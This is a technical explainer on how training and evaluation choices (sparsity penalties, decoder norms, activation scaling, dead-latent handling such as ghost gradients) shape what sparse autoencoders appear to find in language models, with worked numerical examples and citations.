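# How Training and Evaluation Choices Change What Sparse Autoencoders Appear to Find

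## What a sparse autoencoder is and which choices go into one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those numbers into parts a person can interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings as well as its outputs. The concepts an SAE seems to find depend partly on its training text, its size, its sparsity penalty and its random starting point.

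A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. SAEs usually work on the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, or on the neurons of an MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

### Neurons and superposition

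Some neurons, meaning entries in one of these MLP vectors, stand for one concept, but many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call those neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so you can infer little from knowing that it is active.

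The leading explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction (a particular mixture of neurons) and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* right-angled directions grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrates the effect in a small network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Overlap does little harm when features are rare, because two of them are seldom present together.

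It is less certain whether large language models work this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one context, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Barez and colleagues add that methods like SAEs can recover interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so interpretable results from an SAE do not prove the superposition hypothesis that motivated it.

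### The equations, with an example by hand

An SAE approximates each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The encoder computes how strongly each direction is present, and the decoder adds the directions back up:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M$$

Here x has n entries and f has M, with M usually much larger than n. Each of the M hidden units is a latent. Latent i has an encoder vector (row i of W_enc), which determines when it fires, an activation value f_i, and a decoder vector d_i, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction x̂. The decoder vectors together form the dictionary. The function σ was originally ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower a loss:

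$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_M)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which is meant to keep most latents at zero. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent is a part of the SAE and may or may not match a feature, which is something the studied network uses.

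Suppose a sparse autoencoder has three latents with decoder vectors d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Its biases are zero, and its encoder vectors start as copies of the decoder vectors. For the activation x = (3, 4), the encoder gives 3 for latent 1, 4 for latent 2, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for latent 3. All three values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the decoder returns 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). This is double the input, so the squared error is 9 + 16 = 25.

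Training can fix this by tilting the encoder vectors. Suppose latent 1's encoder vector becomes (1, −1) and latent 2's becomes (−2, 1). Their values are now −1 and −2, so ReLU sets both to zero, and latent 3 alone reconstructs the input exactly as 5(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Bricken and colleagues saw this kind of tilt in their trained SAEs, where latents with similar decoder vectors had encoder vectors that pointed further apart.

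But latents 1 and 2 could have reconstructed (3, 4) without latent 3, since 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1) = (3, 4). Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, so only the penalty distinguishes them. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for latent 3, so training moves toward latent 3. If the language model was really using two separate features that happened to occur together, the SAE has merged them, and the loss would not reveal the mistake. Bricken and colleagues had a similar worry about their own results, which included more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics. They thought the L1 penalty might be favoring sparsity too strongly, though they also suspected that the model did distinguish some of these cases.

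The penalty also distorts activation sizes. If latent 3 fires with strength a, the loss is (5 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent settles at 4.5 instead of the correct 5. Researchers call this shrinkage. L1 training also needs some rule about the length of decoder vectors, because halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector would halve the penalty without changing the output.

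### From one-layer models to production models

Work on SAEs for language models grew rapidly after two papers in late 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied small open models from the Pythia family. Bricken and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Larger SAEs followed in 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

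Laboratories still use SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" for characterizing safety-relevant behaviour. Members of the company's interpretability team typically start from transcripts in which a model did something worrying and look for the latents that were active.

### The basic measures

L0 is the average number of latents that fire per input. In the worked example, it fell from 3 to 1. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation. For the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, L0 was under 300 and explained variance was at least 65%.

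A dead latent fires on no input over a long stretch of data, but the number of dead latents depends on the window or threshold used to define them. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used a window of 10 million tokens. By that rule, the share of dead latents on Claude 3 Sonnet was about 2% with 1 million latents, 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million. When choosing latents to restart during training, Bricken and colleagues looked back over 12,500 steps of 8,192 activations, or roughly 100 million. Barez and colleagues suggest using a firing rate instead, such as fewer than 0.01% of tokens (one in 10,000), and say the threshold should vary with the setting. Latents in Bricken and colleagues' SAEs typically fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so many working latents would count as dead under the 0.01% rule.

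Researchers also replace the real activation with the reconstruction in the language model and measure how much worse its predictions get. The score depends heavily on the baseline. On the customary scale, where 0% is the model's performance with the activation set to zero, the 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2%. But setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred another scale, on which GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

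An SAE can be sparse and accurate without being useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a latent for every possible activation could reconstruct everything perfectly using one active latent per token, and would teach us nothing. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty of evaluating SAEs to the lack of a list of a language model's true features to check against.

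### Variants

The main SAE types differ in how they limit the number of active latents. The ReLU type described above uses an L1 penalty. TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the k largest encoder values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty and k sets L0 directly. In the worked example, TopK with k = 1 gets the right answer from the untilted encoder because it keeps the 5 and discards the 3 and the 4. With k = 2, it returns (3, 8).

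*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch. For n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across the batch, so some inputs get more latents than others. In the paper's tests, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that an input's result does not depend on the other inputs in its batch. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presents JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own learned threshold, set values below it to zero and leave values above it unchanged. Their penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their sizes as L1 does, which avoids shrinkage. Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nesting dolls, have to reconstruct the activation several times, first from a small initial portion of the dictionary and then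 from larger portions that contain it. The aim is for general concepts to settle in the early latents.

Which variant performs better depends on the model and the measure. On OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU and better preserved the language model's predictions. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level, but it preserved predictions better only at the sparsest setting, k = 16.

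### Having a language model describe the latents

A trained SAE has far too many unlabelled directions to inspect by hand. The standard remedy is automated interpretability, which researchers at OpenAI first devised for neurons. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on each token of new passages. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In examples from Cunningham and colleagues, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that the second description was useless for predicting the latent's activations. On average, their latents scored well above neurons and random directions in the early layers, but the lead shrank to almost nothing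 in the last layer.

The score doesn't penalize overly broad explanations enough. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every "stop" still scores well.

In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues ran the same procedure on an SAE trained on a transformer with randomized weights, and its latents got a higher median score than those from the real model. Many of the randomized model's latents fired only on one particular token, which is easy to describe and predict. Human graders, who also looked at each latent's effect on the output, preferred the real model's latents. A high score therefore means that someone can describe when a latent fires, but the pattern may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

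### The choices

Training or evaluating an SAE requires the following choices, which published studies have made differently. Even the random seed matters. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs that differed only in seed and did not get the same latents each time.

| Stage | Choice | Settings in published work |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Source of activations | MLP neurons of a one-layer model (Bricken and colleagues); residual stream at the middle layer (Templeton and colleagues) |
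| Training | Amount of data | 1 billion tokens (Bussmann and colleagues); 40 billion for the largest SAE (Gao and colleagues) |
| Training | Activation scale | Average squared length equal to the number of dimensions (Templeton and colleagues); every vector at length 1 (Gao and colleagues) |
| Training | Centering | Bias initialized at the geometric median of the data (Bricken and colleagues) |
| Training | Decoder length | Fixed at 1 (Bricken and colleagues); free, with a penalty weighted by length (Templeton and colleagues) |
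| Training | Encoder weights | Tied to the decoder (Cunningham and colleagues); separate, but starting as a copy of it (Gao and colleagues) |
| Training | Dictionary size | From 512 latents (Bricken and colleagues) to 34 million (Templeton and colleagues) |
| Training | Sparsity type and level | L1 with λ = 5 (Templeton and colleagues); BatchTopK with k = 16, 32 or 64 (Bussmann and colleagues) |
| Training | Treatment of dead latents | Periodic restarts (Bricken and colleagues); an extra loss term (Gao and colleagues) |
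| Training | Batch size | 4,096 (Bussmann and colleagues); 8,192 (Bricken and colleagues) |
| Training | Random seed | 96 different seeds (Gerasimov and colleagues) |
| Evaluation | Baseline for prediction loss | Zeroed activations, or equivalent pretraining compute (both in Gao and colleagues) |
| Evaluation | Definition of "dead" | Silent for 10 million tokens (Templeton and colleagues); firing rate below 0.01% (Barez and colleagues) |
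| Evaluation | Latents examined | 150 per method (Cunningham and colleagues); a hand-picked few, in depth (Bricken and colleagues) |
| Evaluation | Test of a description | Correlation with real activations (Cunningham and colleagues); precision and recall of token patterns (Gao and colleagues) |
| Evaluation | Comparison | Neurons and random directions (Cunningham and colleagues); a randomized transformer (Bricken and colleagues) |

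Some of these settings were chosen without controlled tests. Bricken and colleagues say they support their training recipe with intuition and anecdotal evidence rather than rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient at a time), because they added the ingredients at different times and the ingredients interact.

### Claims about content and claims about usefulness

Researchers draw two sorts of conclusion from SAEs, and a change of setup can undermine one without affecting the other. A content claim has the form "the model represents X". For instance, Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. This is a discovery about Claude only if the latent reflects something in the model and isn't explained entirely by the SAE's settings or training text. Even a sound content claim may imply less than it seems to. Templeton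 and colleagues also found latents connected with lying and deception, but they warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying are different things.

A usefulness claim is a claim that SAEs help with a task, such as spotting a harmful request or changing how a model writes. It can be true even if the latents match nothing fundamental in the network, since a crude detector may still be good enough for the task. Supporting it requires comparing SAEs with other methods. Barez and colleagues note that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) is more direct when a researcher already knows which concept to look for.

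A comparison of SAEs also needs a definite task. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers compared an ordinary SAE with one trained on the average activation of a whole conversational turn, using a language model as the judge. The ordinary SAE's latents identified the right turn among ten candidates 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the turn-averaged SAE's latents. But the judge preferred the turn-averaged SAE's latents 77% of the time when the task was to describe a turn completely.

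## Decoder norms, activation scale and the sparsity penalty

Two SAEs can produce identical reconstructions even if their latent activations differ by an arbitrary factor. A latent's activation value therefore means little unless you know the length of its decoder vector, the scale of the input activations and the penalty coefficient λ.

### The rescaling loophole

The trick mentioned earlier, halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, works with any factor. Take one latent with encoder vector w, encoder bias b and decoder vector d. Its activation is f = ReLU(w·x + b). Now multiply w and b by a number s between 0 and 1, and divide d by s. ReLU passes positive factors straight through, so the activation becomes sf, and the latent's contribution to the reconstruction is

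$$(s f)\left(\tfrac{1}{s}\,d\right) = f\,d$$

The reconstruction is unchanged, and so is L0, because the latent fires on the same inputs. But the latent's L1 penalty has fallen from λf to λsf.

In the earlier worked example, the sparsity penalty was 0.5 for latent 3 alone and 0.7 for the pair. Rescaling every latent with s = 0.01 reduces these penalties to 0.005 and 0.007, so the difference that moved training toward the sparser solution almost disappears. If decoder vectors can grow freely, every further cut in s lowers the loss, and eventually the penalty does nothing to encourage sparsity.

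The same ambiguity affects steering. Forcing latent 3 to a value of 1 adds a vector of length 1 to the model's activation before the rescaling and one of length 100 after it. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) therefore recommends recording decoder norms and input normalization, and stating how an intervention's strength translates into activation space.

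TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty for rescaling to reduce, but rescaling a single latent can still change which latents a TopK SAE keeps, because TopK compares the latents' values. In the worked example, the untilted encoder gave values of 3, 4 and 5. Doubling the encoder vector of latent 2 would make TopK with k = 1 keep latent 2 instead of latent 3. Gao and colleagues consider decoder normalization necessary for L1 SAEs and optional for TopK, but they kept it in all their experiments because it slightly lowered the reconstruction error.

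### Two repairs

The older repair fixes every decoder vector at length 1. After each training step, the program divides each vector by its length. This interferes with Adam, the usual optimizer, which bases each step on running averages of past gradients. The part of a gradient that points along d would only change the vector's length, and the reset undoes that change, but Adam's averages still contain it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, follow the standard remedy, which removes the parallel part before the step:

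$$g \leftarrow g - (g \cdot d)\,d$$

For d = (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient g = (1, 0), the overlap g·d is 0.6, so the corrected gradient is g − 0.6d = (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to d. A step in that direction still lengthens the vector slightly, so it still has to be divided by its length.

Fixing the length of the decoder vectors also affects other parts of the loss. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights. When the decoder vectors have unit length, the decoder's share of that penalty is constant, so the same coefficient regularizes only the encoder.

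In April 2024 Anthropic published a different repair, which lets decoder vectors take any length and charges for it:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1\|d_1\| + f_2\|d_2\| + \dots + f_M\|d_M\|)$$

Multiplying a latent's activation f by s and its decoder vector d by 1/s leaves f‖d‖ unchanged, so this rescaling can't lower a penalty on that product. After training, one can convert the SAE to unit decoder norm without changing its output. The conversion multiplies each latent's encoder vector and encoder bias by ‖d‖ and divides its decoder vector by ‖d‖. For example, a latent with activation 0.5 and decoder vector (6, 8), of length 10, becomes one with activation 5 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). Activation sizes should be compared only after this conversion.

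The team believed this was its most important change since 2023. But it wrote, "We haven't ablated every decision", and the recipe also changed the initialization, the learning-rate schedule and the treatment of dead latents. The team judged changes mainly by whether they lowered the training loss, which it acknowledged is not the final objective. Sparsity can also differ when the loss is nearly equal. In some cases, training twice as long with half the latents changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

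### Shrinkage

Closing the loophole does not remove shrinkage, the bias toward small activations seen in the worked example. For a feature of true strength g, the loss (g − a)² + λa has slope −2(g − a) + λ, which is zero at a = g − λ/2. If g is below λ/2, the best value is a = 0 and the latent never represents the feature. The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature above that threshold, which distorts their ratios. With λ = 1, features of strength 1 and 5 get activations of 0.5 and 4.5, so a fivefold difference looks ninefold.

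The formula does not include how often the feature occurs. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, tested these predictions on the small model Pythia-70M. In the first five layers, the reconstructions had on average 84% to 89% of the length of the originals, but in the last layer they had 99.5%. Wright and Sharkey then froze the encoder, dropped the penalty, and retrained the decoder with an extra scale factor for each latent. Squared error fell by 9%, and the damage to the language model's predictions, measured in perplexity, fell by 24%. Weaker latents needed proportionally larger corrections, as predicted, but so did more frequent ones, which the formula does not explain.

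Wright and Sharkey used a sparsity coefficient of 0.002, while Anthropic's default is 5. Part of the gap arises because they average the squared error over the activation's 512 entries instead of summing it. With a summed error, their coefficient would be 0.002 × 512, or about 1. Even then, the two settings are hard to compare because the activations also differed in scale.

Rescaling an SAE's activations after training does not undo all the harm done by the L1 penalty. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced an SAE in which one part decides whether a latent fires and another estimates how strongly, with the L1 penalty applied only to the first. The Gated SAE's reconstructions had the right size, while an ordinary SAE's were too small, and more so as λ grew. The paper also tested ordinary SAEs with their directions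 frozen and a corrective scale and shift learned for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap to the Gated SAE, which suggests that L1 training had also learned worse directions.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated a test by Gao and colleagues that keeps the set of active latents for each input and recomputes only their strengths. This closed 91% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap and raised its activations by nearly a quarter on average, while a TopK SAE's average did not change. This result is compatible with the previous one, though the two seem to conflict. Choosing new strengths separately for every input is a far more flexible correction than one scale and shift per latent, so it can hide imperfect directions. The evidence consistently indicates that L1 activations are too small and that TopK activations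 have no such systematic bias.

### Penalties that spare strong activations

In February 2024, Anthropic tried a penalty that shrinks strong activations less than L1 does. It replaced each latent's penalty of λa with (A/B) tanh(Ba), where A and B are constants. Near zero, this penalty behaves like L1 with slope A, but its slope falls toward zero as a grows. With A = B = 1, a latent with an activation of 5 would shrink by about 0.0001, compared with 0.5 under L1 with λ = 1.

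The tanh SAEs did better on the usual measures, recovering more of the language model's performance at a given L0, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to latents that fired very often, the most active of them on more than 10% of tokens. Changing A, B and details of the architecture did not help, so they stopped pursuing the approach. One theory was that L1 does something useful by penalizing strong activations. Under the simplest version of this theory, raising the tanh penalty enough should have eliminated the frequent latents, but it did not.

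This is a clear case of better sparsity and reconstruction scores coming with less interpretable latents. Anthropic nonetheless returned to a tanh penalty in its January 2025 recipe, this time with JumpReLU thresholds and with activations multiplied by the decoder norm inside the tanh. The team again had not extensively ablated its choices, so it is unclear from the recipe alone which part made the penalty usable.

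Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that penalizing strong activations does have one benefit, which is that it discourages SAEs from using latents that partly cancel each other. Many language models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few entries of the vector at a few token positions. They can make most of the variation in a model's activations lie along one direction, 97% of it in GPT-2's middle layer. An SAE can reconstruct a vector of length 6 in that direction with one latent, 6(1, 0), or with two whose sideways parts cancel, 5(0.6, 0.8) + 5(0.6, −0.8). TopK with k = 2 favors neither. If the decoder vectors have unit length, an L1 penalty favors the single latent, because its activation is 6 and the pair's activations sum to 10.

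When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 term to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in a run with another seed rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The penalty's bias toward small activations was an advantage here because it favored some solutions over others that reconstruct equally well.

### Why activation scale matters

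Suppose someone multiplies every activation by c. An SAE with the same directions can keep up by multiplying its biases and latent activations by c too. If its squared error was E and its summed activations were A, the new loss is

$$c^2E + \lambda cA = c^2\left(E + \frac{\lambda}{c}\,A\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets does not affect which solution is best. The same λ therefore acts like λ/c, and it presses c times less hard. The formula for shrinkage gives the effect on a latent that should match the input's full length:

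| Input | True strength | λ | Latent settles at | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 90% |
| (30, 40) | 50 | 1 | 49.5 | 99% |
| (30, 40) | 50 | 10 | 45 | 90% |

The effect is stronger for a penalty that counts active latents, as in the original JumpReLU SAEs. The count does not grow with c, so at a fixed λ the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error falls by a factor of c². A tanh penalty needs a second adjustment besides λ, because scaling the inputs also changes where activations fall relative to the point at which the curve flattens.

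The forum post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* shows that activation lengths differ across the layers of GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2 and Gemma, and reports that sparsity varied widely between layers in one training run. It concludes that longer inputs suffer more from shrinkage. By the derivation above, longer inputs lose the same absolute amount as shorter ones, and so a smaller proportion, which makes this explanation less sound than the post's observations.

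Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by one constant, chosen so that the average length of an activation is √n, where n is its number of entries. This is meant to make λ mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes, but it only partly works. With λ = 5 and 131,072 latents, Anthropic's SAEs had an L0 of 39 on the MLP of a one-layer model, 70 on an MLP in a four-layer model, and 33 on that model's residual stream. If a paper reports λ but not L0, readers can't tell how sparse its SAE was.

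The effect of λ also depends on which average is used to rescale the activations. Suppose 99 tokens have activations of length 10 and one has an activation of length 1,000. The mean length is about 20, but the root mean square length is about 100. If the target is 64, rescaling by the mean gives the ordinary tokens a length of about 32, while rescaling by the root mean square gives them a length of about 6. With the same λ, the sparsity penalty on those 99 tokens is then about five times larger relative to reconstruction error.

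### One constant, per-token normalization and LayerNorm

Instead of scaling the dataset as a whole, one can rescale each token's activation separately. Per-token normalization divides each activation by its own length. LayerNorm, which many language models apply internally, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Three small vectors show the difference:

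| Activation | Divided by 10 | Divided by own length | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 6) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.16, 0.31, 0.94) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |
| (10, 20, 60) | (1, 2, 6) | (0.16, 0.31, 0.94) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |
| (11, 12, 16) | (1.1, 1.2, 1.6) | (0.48, 0.53, 0.70) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |

Scaling all activations by a single constant preserves all relative differences between tokens, including those in length. Dividing each activation by its length keeps only its direction. LayerNorm also removes the mean of the activation's entries. A program can save the discarded values and restore them after decoding. *ScopeSAE* (2026) does this with each token's mean and standard deviation so that a single SAE can train on activations from different layers. Even then, the latents don't encode the information that normalization removed.

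Under TopK, an activation's length alone hardly affects which latents fire. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that rescaling a token multiplies all its latents' values by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged (strictly, this requires encoder biases of zero). BatchTopK ranks values across tokens, so length matters a great deal. For example, the untilted encoder from the worked example gives values of 3, 4 and 5 for the activation (3, 4), and 30, 40 and 50 for (30, 40). With k = 1, BatchTopK keeps two values across the two tokens. These are 50 and 40, both from the longer token, so it reconstructs nothing of the shorter one.

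Activation scale also changes the score an SAE receives. Delisle and Tan evaluated one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which normalize each token. On normalized activations, the share of variation left unexplained was about the same with and without the dominant direction. On raw activations, the unexplained share was 10.9 times as large outside the dominant direction as it was overall. Their own SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of all variation in raw activations but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. An explained variance of 99.96% may therefore show little more than that the SAE has learned one direction with very large activations.

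A few tokens can cause a large gap between the two shares. For Alibaba's released Qwen SAEs, removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with the largest norms at the layers tested reduced the ratio between the shares from at least 92 to about 1.03.

Whitening goes further than any of these methods by transforming the data so that every direction has equal variance and no two are correlated. Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) argue in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* that this keeps training from favouring high-variance directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening cut the error outside the dominant direction by 39% but raised total error to 2.4 times its usual value.

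### Scoring by direction

Naihin and Stambler argue that an SAE's encoder should mostly ignore length, because many current models remove it before each layer reads the residual stream. In their test on Qwen3-8B, swapping the directions of two tokens' activations disturbed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. They replaced the usual encoder score with

$$\text{score} = e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x, w) + \text{bias}$$

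where a and b are learned and x is the activation after subtracting the decoder bias. With a = 1 this is the ordinary score up to a constant, and with a = 0 length has no influence. Training settled at about 0.26 when all latents shared one exponent. At equal explained variance (0.77), the best single latent for a labelled concept classified text with 81% accuracy on average, compared with 67% for a standard BatchTopK SAE. Most of the standard SAE's latents had no counterpart in the new dictionary, and 86% of those latents' activity fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations.

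The advantage was only 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B, and the standard SAE did better on sentiment. It also did better in deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, possibly because some information about length remains there. Language models judged about a fifth of the latents interpretable for both types of SAE, so the gain comes from covering particular concepts, not from making the average latent clearer.

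The same paper reports a rare factorial ablation, which tests the settings in combination, on a related design called the magnitude-bypass SAE. Its latents depend only on the activation's direction and take values between 0 and 1. After decoding, the SAE rescales its reconstruction to the length of the original activation, a step called norm restoration. The ablation compares SAEs trained on layer 27 of Qwen3-8B with and without this step, and with and without unit-length constraints on the encoder and decoder vectors. With norm restoration, explained variance was between 0.550 and 0.558 and no latents died, whatever the constraints. Without it, about 89% of latents died and explained variance fell to between 0.08 and 0.14. Activations at that layer have a length of about 407, and about 80 active latents with values of at most 1 and unit-length decoder vectors cannot produce a reconstruction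 that long. Without norm restoration, training also failed when the decoder vectors were free to grow.

These were short runs of 5 million tokens, and the finding holds only for the magnitude-bypass family. The encoder constraint can be essential in the family with learned exponents, which has no norm restoration in its recommended form. When all latents shared one exponent, removing the constraint left 93% of them dead. The starting scale also matters in this family. On one layer of Mistral-7B, where activations have a norm of only about 6, an initial score scale of 64 left every latent dead.

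The ablation also doesn't show that decoder norms are unimportant in general. All these SAEs used BatchTopK and had no L1 penalty, so there was no such penalty to reduce by shrinking activations and enlarging decoder norms to compensate.

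## Dead latents and mean-centering

Latents also die in ordinary SAEs, and the number that die depends on both the network under study and the SAE's settings. An SAE reported to have 32,000 latents has only about 9,600 working ones if 70% are dead.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Take a latent with encoder vector w, encoder bias b and decoder vector d. Let z = w·x + b be its value before ReLU, f its activation, and e = x − x̂ the reconstruction error. For one input, the gradients of the squared error are

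$$\frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial w} = -2\,(e\cdot d)\,\mathrm{ReLU}'(z)\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial d} = -2\,f\,e$$

ReLU′(z), the slope of ReLU, is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If z = −2, then f is 0 and both gradients are zero, even if d points exactly along the SAE's reconstruction error. A small change to w that raises z to −1.9 would still leave f at 0. A healthy latent is off for most inputs but learns from the rest, whereas a dead latent is off for every input, so both gradients are always zero. Under TopK, even a latent with a positive z gets no gradient unless its z is among the k largest.

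The L1 penalty makes this more likely because it pushes a latent's activation down every time the latent fires. In Anthropic's widest early SAEs, most latents fired extremely rarely, and the researcher Neel Nanda found that the encoder vectors of these latents all pointed in nearly the same direction, even across random seeds. In February 2024, Anthropic explained the shared direction as a by-product of latents dying, so it need not reflect a real property of the language model. On this account, the latents had never found a useful decoder direction. The SAE subtracted a bias from each activation before encoding it, so neurons that were only weakly active gave the encoder a nearly constant input. Weights of the opposite sign on those neurons therefore acted like a negative bias, and training under the L1 penalty used them to push the failing latents down.

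### Resampling and ghost gradients

Resampling replaces the encoder and decoder vectors of dead latents at intervals during training. The new vectors are chosen to fit inputs that the live latents reconstruct badly.

In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, which instead give dead latents an artificial gradient. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the reconstruction error e as usual.
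2. It runs the SAE again using only the dead latents, meaning those that have been silent for 2 million tokens, and replaces ReLU with the exponential function.
3. It scales the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of e.
4. It computes the squared error between that output and e, rescales this to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error, and adds it to the loss.

The exponential function is always positive and increasing. At z = −2, ReLU has an output and slope of 0, but the exponential gives 0.135 for both. The dead latent therefore receives a gradient, which turns its decoder vector toward the missing part of the reconstruction and tends to raise z until the latent fires normally.

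Anthropic found that this method left very few dead latents, and often none. With the same number of live latents, the SAEs did as well as resampled ones or better. The method roughly doubled the compute required, but Anthropic thought this was often worthwhile because very wide SAEs could lose more than half their latents even with resampling.

### A bug that lowered the loss

A month later, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead for the first K steps of training, so all of them had received ghost gradients. The bug caused no visible failure, and removing it made the training loss worse. The loss being compared included only the squared error and the L1 term, so the ghost term's own value cannot explain the difference.

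The January description of ghost gradients differs from the method in Anthropic's code. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers reported on their own version in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. It kept latents alive, but at a given L0 it usually preserved the language model's predictions less well than resampling did. By differentiating the ghost loss, they found a likely reason. The update each dead latent receives is inversely proportional to the number of dead latents, so a single dead latent in a wide SAE gets a very large update. When they multiplied the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that were dead (0.1 if 10% were dead), the method performed about as well as resampling on models ranging from one layer to 2.8 billion parameters.

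This correction may also explain why the bug helped. With the original loss, results improved steadily as the researchers lengthened the period in which every latent counted as dead, from 0 to 100,000 steps. With the corrected loss, the period's length made little difference. Google DeepMind conjectured that counting every latent as dead had shrunk the oversized updates, which would mean the bug partly compensated for a flaw in the method's design.

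Relative to resampling, ghost gradients did better for SAEs trained on an MLP block's output than for SAEs trained on its neurons, although the output is just a linear function of those neurons plus a constant. The researchers thought insufficient tuning might explain the difference.

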